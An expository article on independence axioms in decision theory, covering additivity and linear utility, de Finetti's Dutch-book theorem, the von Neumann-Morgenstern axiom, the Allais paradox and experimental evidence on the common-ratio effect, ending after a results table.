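# Independence axioms in choice theory and the preferences they characterise, from linear utility to spherical indifference curves

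## Preferences over vectors and their utility functions

An independence axiom requires a person's ranking of two options to stay the same when both change in the same way. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee would also have to prefer tea and a biscuit to coffee and a biscuit. Economists, political scientists and decision theorists study these axioms because the mathematical form of people's preferences depends heavily on which shared changes leave their rankings intact. The best-known independence axiom is part of expected utility theory, the account of choice among gambles that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Chambers and Echenique (2019) proposed a more recent one in *Spherical Preferences*. It covers only shared changes at right angles to both options, and it leads to preferences whose sets of equally good options are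 spheres or flat planes.

### Options as vectors

Work of this kind describes each option by a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), a list of n real numbers. The set of all such vectors is Rⁿ. Vectors such as x = (1, 2, 2) and y = (4, 0, 0) in R³ can represent quite different things.

For a shopper, a vector is a bundle of goods. For example, x = (1, 2, 2) is one loaf, two pints of milk and two eggs, and y = (4, 0, 0) is four loaves. If entries can be negative, the vector is a net trade, with −1 for a loaf handed over. For a voter, each coordinate is an issue, and a vector is a position on all of them. If the issues are spending on schools, hospitals and roads, in billions above or below the present budget, then x raises all three, while y adds four billion to schools and leaves the rest unchanged. Under uncertainty, each coordinate is a possible state of the world, and a vector is an act, which lists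 what one receives in each state. If the states are rain, cloud and sun, x pays $1 in rain and $2 otherwise, and y pays $4 in rain and nothing otherwise. Chambers and Echenique use all of these interpretations, and also one from social choice, where each coordinate is the welfare of one member of a society.

A lottery is a vector of probabilities over fixed outcomes, say three holidays, so its entries cannot be negative and must sum to one. Dividing x by 5 and y by 4 turns them into the lotteries (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (1, 0, 0), the second of which gives the first holiday for certain. Lotteries are easily confused with acts, which list prizes but leave their probabilities open. Adding (0, 0.2, −0.2) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) gives another lottery, but adding it to (1, 0, 0) gives a negative probability. Theories of lotteries therefore combine options by taking probability mixtures, where other theories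 add them.

Vectors of goods leave out what a person wants the goods for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter. Most philosophers therefore rank propositions about how things turn out, whereas economists rank bundles. The advantage of vectors is that they can be added, so one can add the same vector z to two options and ask whether their order changes.

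### Preferences

A preference is a complete and transitive ranking of the options, where x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. The ranking is complete if, for any x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ w imply x ≽ w. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, then x is strictly better than y, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the person is indifferent between x and y, written x ~ y.

Suppose a voter is content with the present budget, the vector (0, 0, 0), and dislikes a proposal more the greater its straight-line distance from that point. This distance is the vector's length, or norm, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²). The norm of x is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and that of y is 4, so x ≻ y. Her ranking is complete and transitive because it follows the numerical order of the norms.

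Real people's preferences can violate completeness and transitivity. Completeness fails if someone cannot say which would be worse, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure of transitivity with a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) gives a similar example with money, in which a person who thinks $1,000 is about the right grant may prefer $955 to $950 but have no sure preference between either sum and $1,080.

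The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back. She is now thirty cents poorer, and the cycle can repeat. The argument works only if she will still pay something for each swap, however much she has already paid. This is close to an independence condition, since her ranking of the stamps must not depend on how much money she holds.

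How much these objections matter depends on how the theory is used. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, separated a predictive use, in which transitivity is a forecast of what people will choose, from a prescriptive one, in which it is advice to revise one of your judgements if they form a cycle. He judged that most of the theories psychologists had tested were "not notoriously good predictors" of individual choice. The theorems hold under either use, but only for rankings that are complete and transitive.

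### Utility functions and indifference curves

A utility function u assigns each option a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure that explained people's preferences. Since Vilfredo Pareto's work in the early twentieth century, they have mostly started with preferences and used utility numbers to represent them.

When there are finitely many options, a utility function always exists. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* constructs one by letting u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as. For the voter's options (0, 0, 0), x and y, this gives utilities of 3, 2 and 1. This method fails with infinitely many options, and some preferences then have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, which ranks pairs by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. Fishburn's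 1968 survey illustrates this with a prisoner of war whom no torture could induce to reveal a secret. The prisoner puts silence first and considers freedom from pain only after that.

A lexicographic preference on R² has no utility function. Suppose it had one, u. For every real number a, the pair (a, 1) is preferred to (a, 0), so there would be a gap between u(a, 0) and u(a, 1). If b is larger than a, then (b, 0) is preferred to (a, 1), so the gaps for different numbers would never overlap. Each gap would contain a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as real numbers. This is impossible, because the rational numbers can be arranged in a list and the real numbers cannot.

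Continuity rules such cases out. A preference is continuous if, whenever xₖ approaches x, yₖ approaches y, and xₖ ≽ yₖ for every k, then x ≽ y as well. Equivalently, for each x, the set of options at least as good as x and the set of options no better than x both contain their boundaries. The lexicographic preference is not continuous, because it ranks (1/k, 0) above (0, 1) for every k but ranks the limit (0, 0) below (0, 1).

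Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that every continuous preference on Rⁿ has a continuous utility function. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2022) recounts that economists had drawn indifference curves for decades, assuming that an underlying utility function existed, until Herman Wold noticed in the 1940s that this needed proof. The paper also shows that "continuous" refers to several different conditions. Some writers, particularly on lotteries, require only that preferences be well-behaved along the line between two options. A preference can also have a utility function without being continuous. For example, if a manager cares only whether profit is above zero, her preference jumps at zero, but a utility function equal to 1 for a profit and 0 otherwise represents it.

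Utility values mean little beyond their order. Both −‖x‖ and −‖x‖² represent the voter's preference. The first gives −3 to x and −4 to y, and the second gives −9 and −16. In general, if u represents a preference and f is strictly increasing over the values that u takes, then f(u) represents the same preference. Here f(t) = −t², which is strictly increasing for t ≤ 0. Utility is, in Fishburn's phrase, "unique up to order-preserving transformations". The gap between x and y is 1 on one scale and 7 on the other, so it does not measure how strongly the voter prefers x.

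Utility functions of different forms can represent the same preference. For example, −‖x‖² and −‖x‖ rank vectors identically, but only the first is a sum with one term for each coordinate, −x₁² − x₂² − x₃². A preference is therefore called linear, additive or quadratic if at least one of its utility functions has that form. Any condition meant to single out such preferences must concern the ranking, which is common to all the utility functions of a preference.

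The options indifferent to a given one usually form a curve when there are two coordinates, called an indifference curve, and a surface when there are three or more. Fishburn draws such curves for a company president who cares about next year's profit and market share. Each curve joins combinations he finds equally good, with less profit offset by more share. The voter's indifference surface through x is a sphere, because it consists of all vectors of length 3, such as (3, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 2). These sets do not depend on which utility function represents the preferences, since an increasing transformation changes only the number attached to each set.

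### Angles, monotonicity and convexity

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates, x·y = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. For the two proposals, x·y = 1×4 + 2×0 + 2×0 = 4. The norm of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, ‖x‖ = √(x·x), and the distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. Here x − y = (−3, 2, 2), so the distance is √17, a little over 4.

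Two vectors are orthogonal, or perpendicular, if their inner product is zero. The vector z = (0, 1, −1) is orthogonal to x, because 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, and to y, because y is zero wherever z is not. In the budget example, z represents moving a billion from roads to hospitals. Pythagoras' theorem holds for orthogonal vectors, so the squared length of x + z = (1, 3, 1) is 11, which is 9 for x plus 2 for z. Chambers and Echenique concede that orthogonality can be hard to interpret in terms of choice.

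Two standard conditions restrict the shape of a preference. A preference is monotone if x ≽ y whenever each coordinate of x is at least as large as the matching coordinate of y, so a monotone preference must rank (2, 2, 2) at least as high as (1, 2, 2). This is natural for money and for most goods, but the voter violates it because (2, 2, 2) is further from the budget she likes. A preference is strictly convex if, whenever x ≽ y and the two differ, their midpoint is strictly better than y. The voter's preference satisfies this condition. For example, the midpoint of x = (1, 2, 2) and y = (4, 0, 0) is (2.5, 1, 1), which has squared length 8.25, compared with 16 for y.

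A shopper who cares only about the total number of items has the linear utility x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the inner product of x with (1, 1, 1). Her preference is monotone because she always prefers more items. It is not strictly convex, because (1, 2, 2), (5, 0, 0) and their midpoint (3, 1, 1) all total 5, so she does not prefer the midpoint to either of the other two.

### Representation theorems

A representation theorem shows that a preference meets certain conditions exactly when it has a utility function of a certain form. Proving that the formula implies the conditions is usually routine, because it only involves checking each condition in turn. Proving the converse requires constructing the formula from the conditions alone.

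Fishburn sorts the conditions on preference into three main types. Order conditions include completeness and transitivity. Archimedean conditions, like continuity above, ensure that numbers can represent preferences over an infinite set of options. Independence conditions give utility its special properties, such as being a sum over coordinates; the other two types establish that a utility function exists but almost nothing about its shape.

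An axiom is easier to test than the equivalent claim about a utility function. This partly answers a doubt raised in *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018), that for an economist who wants to predict behaviour, representation theorems are "no more than equivalence results". Nobody can observe a utility function, and the claim that a voter has an ideal point somewhere in Rⁿ leaves infinitely many candidates to examine. An independence condition covers every set of options that fits its description, so, as Chambers and Echenique point out, choices can falsify it, and one clear violation is enough to do so.

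The voter and the shopper both prefer x = (1, 2, 2) to y = (4, 0, 0), but adding the same vector to both options can reverse the voter's ranking. Adding (0, 1, −1) gives squared lengths of 11 and 18, so she still prefers the first proposal. Adding (−2, 0, 0) instead, a cut of two billion to schools, gives (−1, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 0), with squared lengths 9 and 4. The cut halves the change she disliked in y, and her ranking reverses. The shopper's ranking never reverses, because adding any z changes both of her totals by the same amount. Rankings alone therefore distinguish the two preferences. Given x ≽ y, they differ in which vectors z guarantee that x + z ≽ y + z.

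## Additivity in every direction gives linear utility

The shopper's preference satisfies full additivity, which means that x ≽ y if and only if x + z ≽ y + z, for every vector z. So does any preference with a linear utility function u·x, because adding z changes both utilities by u·z. Conversely, if a continuous preference on Rⁿ satisfies full additivity, there is a vector u such that x ≽ y exactly when u·x ≥ u·y. Its indifference surfaces are parallel planes perpendicular to u, unless u is zero, in which case the person is indifferent between all options.

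### The half-space proof

Let P be the set of vectors at least as good as zero, {x : x ≽ 0}. Adding −y to both sides turns x ≽ y into x − y ≽ 0, so x ≽ y exactly when x − y belongs to P. P therefore determines the whole preference, and it remains to find the shape of P.

If a and b belong to P, so does a + b. Since a ≽ 0, full additivity gives a + b ≽ b, and since b ≽ 0, transitivity gives a + b ≽ 0. Khan and Uyanık (2020) prove in *Binary Relations in Mathematical Economics* that an additive ranking is transitive if and only if its comparisons can be summed in this way, so that x ≽ y and x′ ≽ y′ together imply x + x′ ≽ y + y′. Adding a to itself repeatedly shows that P contains every positive whole multiple of a.

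If P contains a, it also contains a/m for every positive whole number m. Otherwise, completeness would give 0 ≻ a/m, and adding −a/m to both sides would give −a/m ≻ 0. Summing m copies of this would give −a ≻ 0, and so 0 ≻ a, which contradicts a belonging to P. Hence P contains a/m and all its positive whole multiples, and so every positive rational multiple of a. Any positive real multiple of a is a limit of positive rational ones, so by continuity P contains it too.

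P is therefore a closed convex cone, meaning that it contains its boundary and every sum of its vectors with non-negative weights. By completeness, either x ≽ 0 or 0 ≽ x for each x, and 0 ≽ x means that −x ≽ 0. So P and its mirror image −P together fill the space. In the plane, P must then be a half-plane or the whole plane, because a wedge narrower than 180 degrees leaves gaps between itself and its mirror image, and a wider wedge that isn't the whole plane is not convex.

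The same holds in any number of dimensions. If P is the whole space, the person is indifferent between all options and u = 0 represents her preference. Otherwise, take a vector b outside P, let c be the point of P nearest to b, and set u = c − b. A standard theorem on convex cones then gives u·x ≥ 0 for every x in P, so P lies inside the half-space {x : u·x ≥ 0}. P also contains every point of that half-space. If u·x > 0, then u·(−x) < 0, so −x is not in P and therefore x is in P. If u·x = 0, then x is the limit of the vectors x + u/k as k grows. These vectors have a positive inner product with u, so they belong to P, and by continuity x does too. Hence x ≽ y exactly when u·(x − y) ≥ 0, which is the linear representation.

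### What happens without each premise

The lexicographic preference on R² satisfies full additivity but is not continuous. Adding the same z to two pairs does not change which has the larger first coordinate or, if those are equal, which has the larger second. For this preference, the set P is the right half of the plane with only the upper half of the boundary line. P is a convex cone, and together with its mirror image it fills the plane, but it is not closed because it contains (1/k, −1) for every positive integer k but not the limit (0, −1). The last step of the proof therefore fails, and this preference has no utility function of any form.

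Majority voting is complete, continuous and additive, but not transitive. Suppose three people each care about a different coordinate and vote on every pair, so that x ≽ y means x is at least as large as y in at least two of the three coordinates. Then (1, 1, −3), (1, −3, 1) and (−3, 1, 1) each beat zero by two votes to one. If the ranking were also transitive, their sum would have to beat zero, but the sum is (−1, −1, −1), which loses to zero unanimously.

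Suppose x ≽ y exactly when x is at least as large as y in every coordinate. This ranking is additive and transitive but incomplete, since it cannot compare (1, 0) with (0, 1). In the plane, its cone P is a quadrant. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) handles such incomplete rankings by taking all the half-spaces that contain the cone. Each corresponds to a linear utility function that extends the ranking to a complete one, and x ≽ y holds when x has at least as much utility as y under all these functions.

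Under a slightly stronger form of continuity, completeness need not be assumed. Uyanik and Khan derive a theorem of Wilhelm Neuefeind and Walter Trockel about additive rankings that satisfy a weak form of transitivity and do not rank all vectors equally. Such a ranking must be complete, transitive and linear if the set of vectors at least as good as zero contains its boundary and the set of vectors strictly better than zero contains none of its boundary. The quadrant fails the second condition because (1, 0) is strictly better than zero, but (1, −ε) is not for any ε > 0, however small. Uyanik and Khan also prove that full additivity is equivalent to independence under mixing for complete, transitive and suitably continuous preferences on a vector space. When the options are lotteries, independence under mixing is the condition that makes utility linear in probabilities.

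### Probabilities from preferences over money

Suppose the vectors are acts with monetary payoffs, and the person has a monotone preference and is not indifferent among all acts. A ticket that pays $1 in state i and nothing otherwise is then at least as good as no ticket, so uᵢ ≥ 0. Since the weights uᵢ are not all zero, dividing them by their sum gives non-negative numbers p₁, …, pₙ that sum to one. These numbers can serve as probabilities, and the person ranks acts by their expected value, p·x. They are unique because only positive multiples of u define the same half-space.

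This is a modern form of a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who set out his theory of subjective probability in terms of prices and bets in *La prévision* (1937). Wakker and Zank (1999), in *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility*, equate his assumption that every act has a fair price with completeness and continuity, and his ban on sure losses with additivity and a strict form of monotonicity. Khan and Uyanık leave monotonicity out when they restate the theorem, but it is needed, because the utility function x₁ − x₂ satisfies all the other axioms and yet describes someone who prefers less money in state 2.

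We can work out a person's probabilities from her fair prices. Suppose the states are rain, cloud and sun, and her fair price for an act is the amount c that makes her indifferent between the act and (c, c, c), which pays c dollars for certain. Suppose her fair price is $1 for y = (4, 0, 0) and also $1 for (2, 1, 0). A quarter of y is a ticket that pays $1 in rain, so that ticket is worth 25 cents to her. The act (2, 1, 0) consists of two rain tickets, worth 50 cents, and one cloud ticket, which must be worth the other 50 cents. One ticket of each kind pays $1 whatever the weather, so the three together are worth $1 and the sun ticket is worth 25 cents. Her probabilities are therefore 1/4 for rain, 1/2 for cloud and 1/4 for sun, and they determine her price for every other act. Her price for x = (1, 2, 2) is 0.25 + 1 + 0.50 = $1.75, so she prefers x to y.

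*De Finetti and the Dutch books* distinguishes three ways to understand the theorem. The theorem can define subjective probabilities as the numbers that explain someone's betting. It can serve as an argument that a rational person maximises expected payoff even when nobody has given her probabilities. Or it can describe a procedure for finding out what she believes.

### The sure-loss argument

*Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* describes de Finetti's own derivation, which starts from the gains on a set of bets. A person names a price pᵢ for each ticket, and an opponent chooses the stakes Sᵢ, positive if she must buy and negative if she must sell. In state j she gains Sⱼ − (p₁S₁ + … + pₙSₙ). If all the stakes equal S, she gains S(1 − p₁ − … − pₙ) in every state. Unless her prices sum to one, the opponent can make this negative by choosing the sign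 of S. Gamblers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss for one side a Dutch book.

A person's other prices can violate additivity even when the prices of her single tickets sum to $1. Suppose the person above still values the rain ticket at 25 cents and the cloud ticket at 50, but values a ticket that pays $1 in rain or cloud at only 65 cents. A bookmaker sells her the two single tickets and buys the joint one from her. Her gains in cents are as follows.

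| Trade | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the rain ticket for 25 | +75 | −25 | −25 |
| Buys the cloud ticket for 50 | −50 | +50 | −50 |
| Sells the rain-or-cloud ticket for 65 | −35 | −35 | +65 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If she valued the joint ticket at more than 75 cents, the bookmaker would reverse all three trades. No bookmaker can force a loss in every state on a person who ranks acts by expected value. She accepts only trades that do not lower her expected value, so together they cannot lower it, but a loss in every state would.

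The bookmaker's scheme works only if the person will buy and sell at the same price, cares about a ticket only for what it pays (and does not, for instance, dislike betting on rain), and accepts each trade at her stated price even though she is making the others as well. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, grants that the scenario is contrived but thinks that critics who dwell on this miss its purpose. Following the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Brian Skyrms, he treats the loss as a dramatic illustration of an inconsistency. The person values the same thing differently under two descriptions, whether or not she ever meets a bookmaker.

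*Dutch Books* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2002) restates de Finetti's principle as a condition on one person's preferences at a single time, so the argument doesn't depend on a sequence of trades in which she might foresee the loss and refuse the last one.

The assumption that she will make all the trades together is harder to defend. A rain ticket and a cloud ticket held together pay what the joint ticket pays, so consistency requires her to value the pair and the joint ticket equally. It does not require the value of the pair to equal the sum of the values she puts on each ticket alone. Armendt gives the example of a traveller who has $2. The bus costs $1, but he would rather take a cab for $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, or make the same bet on a five, but he refuses to take both bets because if he lost both he would have to walk. Each bet is at least as good as nothing,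 but their sum is not, so his set P is not closed under sums. He can avoid the Dutch book by pricing every package by its total payoffs. The sure-loss argument therefore gives him no reason to be additive, because it works only against someone who already adds up the values of separate bets.

### Neutrality to wealth and to risk

The traveller's refusal is reasonable because losing a second dollar would hurt him more than losing the first. Full additivity rules out such a difference. If z is what a person already owns, then x ≽ y exactly when z + x ≽ z + y, so her possessions, whether cash or risky assets, can never affect her choice between two bets. An insurance policy that pays $200,000 if a certain house burns down would have to be worth the same to the house's owner as to a stranger. If both thought the chance of fire was 1 per cent, neither would pay more than $2,000 for it.

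Risk neutrality follows in the same way from the closure of P under multiples. Someone who is indifferent between 50 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads must also be indifferent between $500,000 and a ticket that pays $1,000,000 on heads, but few people are. In *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023) consider additivity natural for market prices, since standard assumptions about trading already imply it, but highly restrictive for an individual's choices. They observe that de Finetti and many later writers on bookmaking assumed additivity "more or less implicitly" and emphasized monotonicity.

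A common reply is to confine the theory to small stakes. Principi and colleagues accept linear utility as reasonable for moderate sums. If someone has a few thousand dollars in the bank, we can infer the same probability from a ten-cent ticket as from a one-dollar ticket. That is enough to define or measure her beliefs, but the restricted theory gives her no reason to maximise expected money when she insures a house or chooses a pension.

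One can also keep the probabilities and give up linear utility, as Wakker and Zank do by replacing additivity with a weaker condition called tradeoff consistency. Suppose that, in one state, a rise from $0 to $10 is enough to compensate a person for some disadvantage in the other states, while a rise from $100 to $110 is not. She evidently values the first rise more, and tradeoff consistency rules out choices in any other state that imply the opposite. Under full additivity, she would have to value the two rises equally. Together with continuity and strict monotonicity, tradeoff consistency gives subjective expected utility, p₁U(x₁) + … + pₙU(xₙ), in which U need not be linear. Additivity in money is the special case in which U is linear.

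Another reply is to keep additivity but count payoffs in utility instead of dollars. The traveller's bets are then no longer alike, because losing his last dollar lowers his utility much more than losing the one before. Armendt thinks this removes most of the reasons for valuing a pair of bets at less than the sum of their separate values. Anyone who still objected to the compounded risk should also object to doubling the stake on a single bet, and so should already have rejected the idea that belief fixes a person's odds whatever the stake. He concedes that this does not cover the opposite case, in which someone pays more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together provide the same cover. This reply also requires a way to measure utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from preferences among lotteries.

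## The independence axiom for lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory combines lotteries by mixing them instead of adding them. The mixture αp + (1−α)r yields p with chance α and r otherwise. With the three holidays as outcomes, let p be (1, 0, 0) and let r be (0, 0.5, 0.5), a coin toss between the second holiday and the third. Mixing p and r in equal parts gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

The independence axiom states that p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r, for all lotteries p, q and r and all α ∈ (0, 1]. For example, if someone prefers holiday A to holiday B, then under the axiom she must also prefer a coin toss between A and a third holiday, C, to a coin toss between B and C.

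### The expected utility theorem

A complete, transitive and continuous preference over lotteries with n possible outcomes satisfies the independence axiom if and only if there are numbers u₁, …, uₙ, one for each outcome, such that p ≽ q exactly when p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ ≥ q₁u₁ + … + qₙuₙ. The sum on the left is the expected utility of p. It is also the inner product u·p, the same linear form that full additivity gives, because independence is a form of additivity.

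To see this, take two pairs of lotteries whose differences point in the same direction, so that p − q = t(p′ − q′) for some t > 0. Rearranging gives p + tq′ = q + tp′. Dividing by 1 + t, and writing α for 1/(1 + t), gives

αp + (1−α)q′ = αq + (1−α)p′.

By independence, mixing both p and q with q′ preserves their ranking, so p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)q′ ≽ αq + (1−α)q′. The lottery on the left equals αq + (1−α)p′, so the second comparison is between p′ and q′, each mixed with q. By independence again, it holds if and only if p′ ≽ q′. When t = 1, the second pair is the first pair shifted by a common vector z, so p ≽ q if and only if p + z ≽ q + z, as long as all four vectors are lotteries.

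The ranking of two lotteries therefore depends only on the direction of their difference, and the half-space proof carries over. The entries of p − q sum to zero, and every vector whose entries sum to zero is a positive multiple of a difference between two lotteries. Let P be the set of such vectors along which a move never makes the person worse off. P contains the sum of any two of its members, because from a lottery that gives every outcome some chance, she can take a small step along one and then along the other. Neither step makes her worse off, so by transitivity the combined step does not either. Continuity and completeness again make P a half-space, unless she is indifferent among all lotteries, and the vector u perpendicular to its boundary lists the utilities of the outcomes. Adding a constant to every uᵢ does not change u·(p − q), and multiplying u by a positive number does not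 change the sign of u·(p − q). No other changes to u preserve the ranking, so utility has an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature.

The mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor published a more general theorem in 1953. It covers any set of options with a suitable mixing operation, including lotteries over infinitely many outcomes. *∀ or ∃ ?* (Segal 2023) restates their independence condition, which requires only that two indifferent options remain indifferent when each is mixed equally with a third: if p ~ q, then ½p + ½r ~ ½q + ½r. Their continuity condition concerns only mixing weights. For any p, q and r, the set of weights at which a mixture of p and q is at least as good as r contains its boundary, and so does the set at which the mixture is no better than r.

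Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that completeness was a suitable idealisation. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, ask when a set of expected utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking, as a set of linear functions represents an incomplete additive ranking. Independence, together with Herstein and Milnor's continuity condition, guarantees that such a set exists when the space of options has finite or countably infinite dimension. In every space of uncountable dimension, some rankings satisfy both conditions but have no such set.

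Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the theorem for finitely many outcomes in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checked each step. The formal version splits independence into one condition for strict preference and one for indifference. For complete preferences, the two conditions together are equivalent to the "if and only if" above. Li's continuity axiom is too strong. It requires that whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q. If q is p, some mixture of p with the worse lottery r would have to be strictly better than p, which independence forbids. The proof is valid, but only someone indifferent among all lotteries can satisfy all its axioms. Restricting the continuity axiom to cases where p ≻ q ≻ r removes the conflict.

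### The probability triangle

Economists draw lotteries over three outcomes in a probability triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best. The middle outcome gets the remaining probability, so it is certain at the origin.

Independence makes the indifference curves in this triangle straight. If p ~ q, mixing both with q gives αp + (1−α)q ~ q, so every lottery on the line between p and q is equally good. The curves are also parallel, because if p ~ q, the person is indifferent between any two lotteries whose difference points in the same direction as p − q.

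The slope of these lines depends on the utility of the middle outcome relative to the other two. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the middle one m and the best 1, a lottery with probability L of the worst outcome and H of the best has expected utility m(1 − L − H) + H, or m − mL + (1−m)H. This is constant along lines of slope m/(1−m). If m is 0.8, the slope is 4, so the person accepts one percentage point more risk of the worst outcome only if the chance of the best rises by at least four points.

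### Risk attitudes

The axioms do not restrict m, so they do not restrict the person's attitude to risk. The traveller in the earlier example has $2, needs $1 for the bus and would rather pay $6 for a cab. We set the utility of walking to 0 and the utility of the cab to 1. We then measure the utility of the bus by finding the lottery between the cab and walking that he considers exactly as good as taking the bus for certain. If that lottery gives him a 60 per cent chance of the cab, the bus has utility 0.6.

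A bet that risks $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six gives him a 1/6 chance of a cab and a 5/6 chance of the bus. Its expected utility is 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.6, or about 0.67, so he prefers it to not betting. If he also makes the same bet on a five, he has a 1/3 chance of a cab and a 2/3 chance of walking, with an expected utility of about 0.33. He therefore takes either bet alone but refuses both together. If his utility were linear in money, he would take both, because each bet gains him about 17 cents on average, whatever else he has staked.

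Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, but the utilities of different sums of money can be any numbers. A person whose utility rises more and more slowly with money avoids fair gambles, and one whose utility rises faster and faster seeks them out. Both satisfy independence. The axiom does require equal changes in probability between the same two outcomes to have equal value, so raising the traveller's chance of a cab instead of a walk from 10 to 20 per cent must be worth as much to him as raising it from 90 to 100.

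### Why a shared branch should not matter

In the usual argument for independence, a random device carries out the mixture. With chance 1−α, the person gets r whichever option she chose, so her choice matters only in the other case, where it determines whether she gets p or q. Segal presents this as the standard reason why the person should rank the two mixtures as she ranks p and q. Similar reasoning about acts, the sure-thing principle, persuaded the statistician Leonard Savage to change his answers to a famous pair of questions, because his first answers violated the axiom. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which 82 per cent of participants wanted their choices to satisfy a closely related rule. Under that rule, replacing one shared part of two lotteries with another should not change their ranking.

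The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1952 that this argument depends on the branches excluding each other. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, illustrate the point with someone who is indifferent between a bottle of red wine and a steak. She can sensibly be indifferent between a lottery that gives her the wine with probability 2/3 and the steak otherwise, and one with the probabilities reversed, because she will consume only one of the two and likes them equally. But she has no reason to be indifferent between a meal of two thirds of a bottle with a third of a steak and one of a third of a bottle with two thirds of a steak. When she has the wine and the steak together, the amount of one affects how much she wants of the other. Similarly, as McCarthy and colleagues remark, few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy independence.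 The argument from exclusive branches therefore does not support full additivity for bundles of goods, even though the two axioms have nearly the same mathematical form.

Branches that exclude each other can still interact through what a person does or feels. In Epstein and Segal's example of a military draft lottery, a young man must make plans before he knows the result, so a possibility that never comes about can still shape his life. Someone may also fear the remorse of losing a gamble when she could have had a prize for certain. Segal grants that this fear may outweigh the argument for independence but denies that it refutes the argument. One could count remorse as part of the outcome, but then the two options would no longer share a branch with the same outcome, and the axiom would not apply to them. If we may redescribe outcomes whenever a violation appears, no choice can count against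 the axiom.

A further difficulty is that the argument describes a two-stage procedure, while the axiom concerns the final probabilities. A 50 per cent chance of playing a lottery that wins half the time gives the same probabilities as a single 25 per cent chance of winning. Segal thinks people probably treat two such gambles differently. If so, they could accept the argument and still violate the axiom.

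### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published his challenge to the axiom in 1953. In it, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Each option pays a prize, in millions of francs, that depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
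| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because they do not want to risk a guaranteed fortune, and D over C because 10 and 11 per cent seem about the same while 500 million is far more than 100 million. These choices violate independence. On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. So A and B each mix a different lottery with a guaranteed 100 million, and C and D mix those same lotteries, respectively and in the same proportions, with a guaranteed payoff of zero.

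No choice of utilities is consistent with preferring both A to B and D to C. Let u(0) = 0, u(500) = 1 and u(100) = m. Preferring A to B requires m > 0.1 + 0.89m, so m must be greater than 10/11. Preferring D to C requires 0.1 > 0.11m, so m must be less than 10/11.

In the probability triangle, A is at (0, 0), B at (0.01, 0.1), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.9, 0.1). The lines AB and CD are parallel and equally long, because moving 89 percentage points of probability from the middle prize to the worst takes A to C and B to D. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C must have indifference curves that are steeper than these lines near the origin and flatter than them near the lower right corner, which economists describe as fanning out.

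Allais also described what economists now call the common-ratio effect. In a version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but choose a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Mixing each of the first two options with a 75 per cent chance of nothing produces the other two, so independence again requires anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first choice to prefer it in the second.

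### Experimental evidence

In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) re-analysed 14,909 pairs of choices from 39 articles and compared the results with those of their similar study of the Allais choices, which had 8,947 pairs. They tested whether more people violated independence in the direction Allais expected than in the opposite direction.

| Effect | Designs | Standard direction | Neither direction | Reverse direction |
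|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais choices | 81 | 38 (46.9%) | 27 (33.3%) | 16 (19.8%) |
| Common ratio | 143 | 85 (59.4%) | 43 (30.1%) | 15 (10.5%) |

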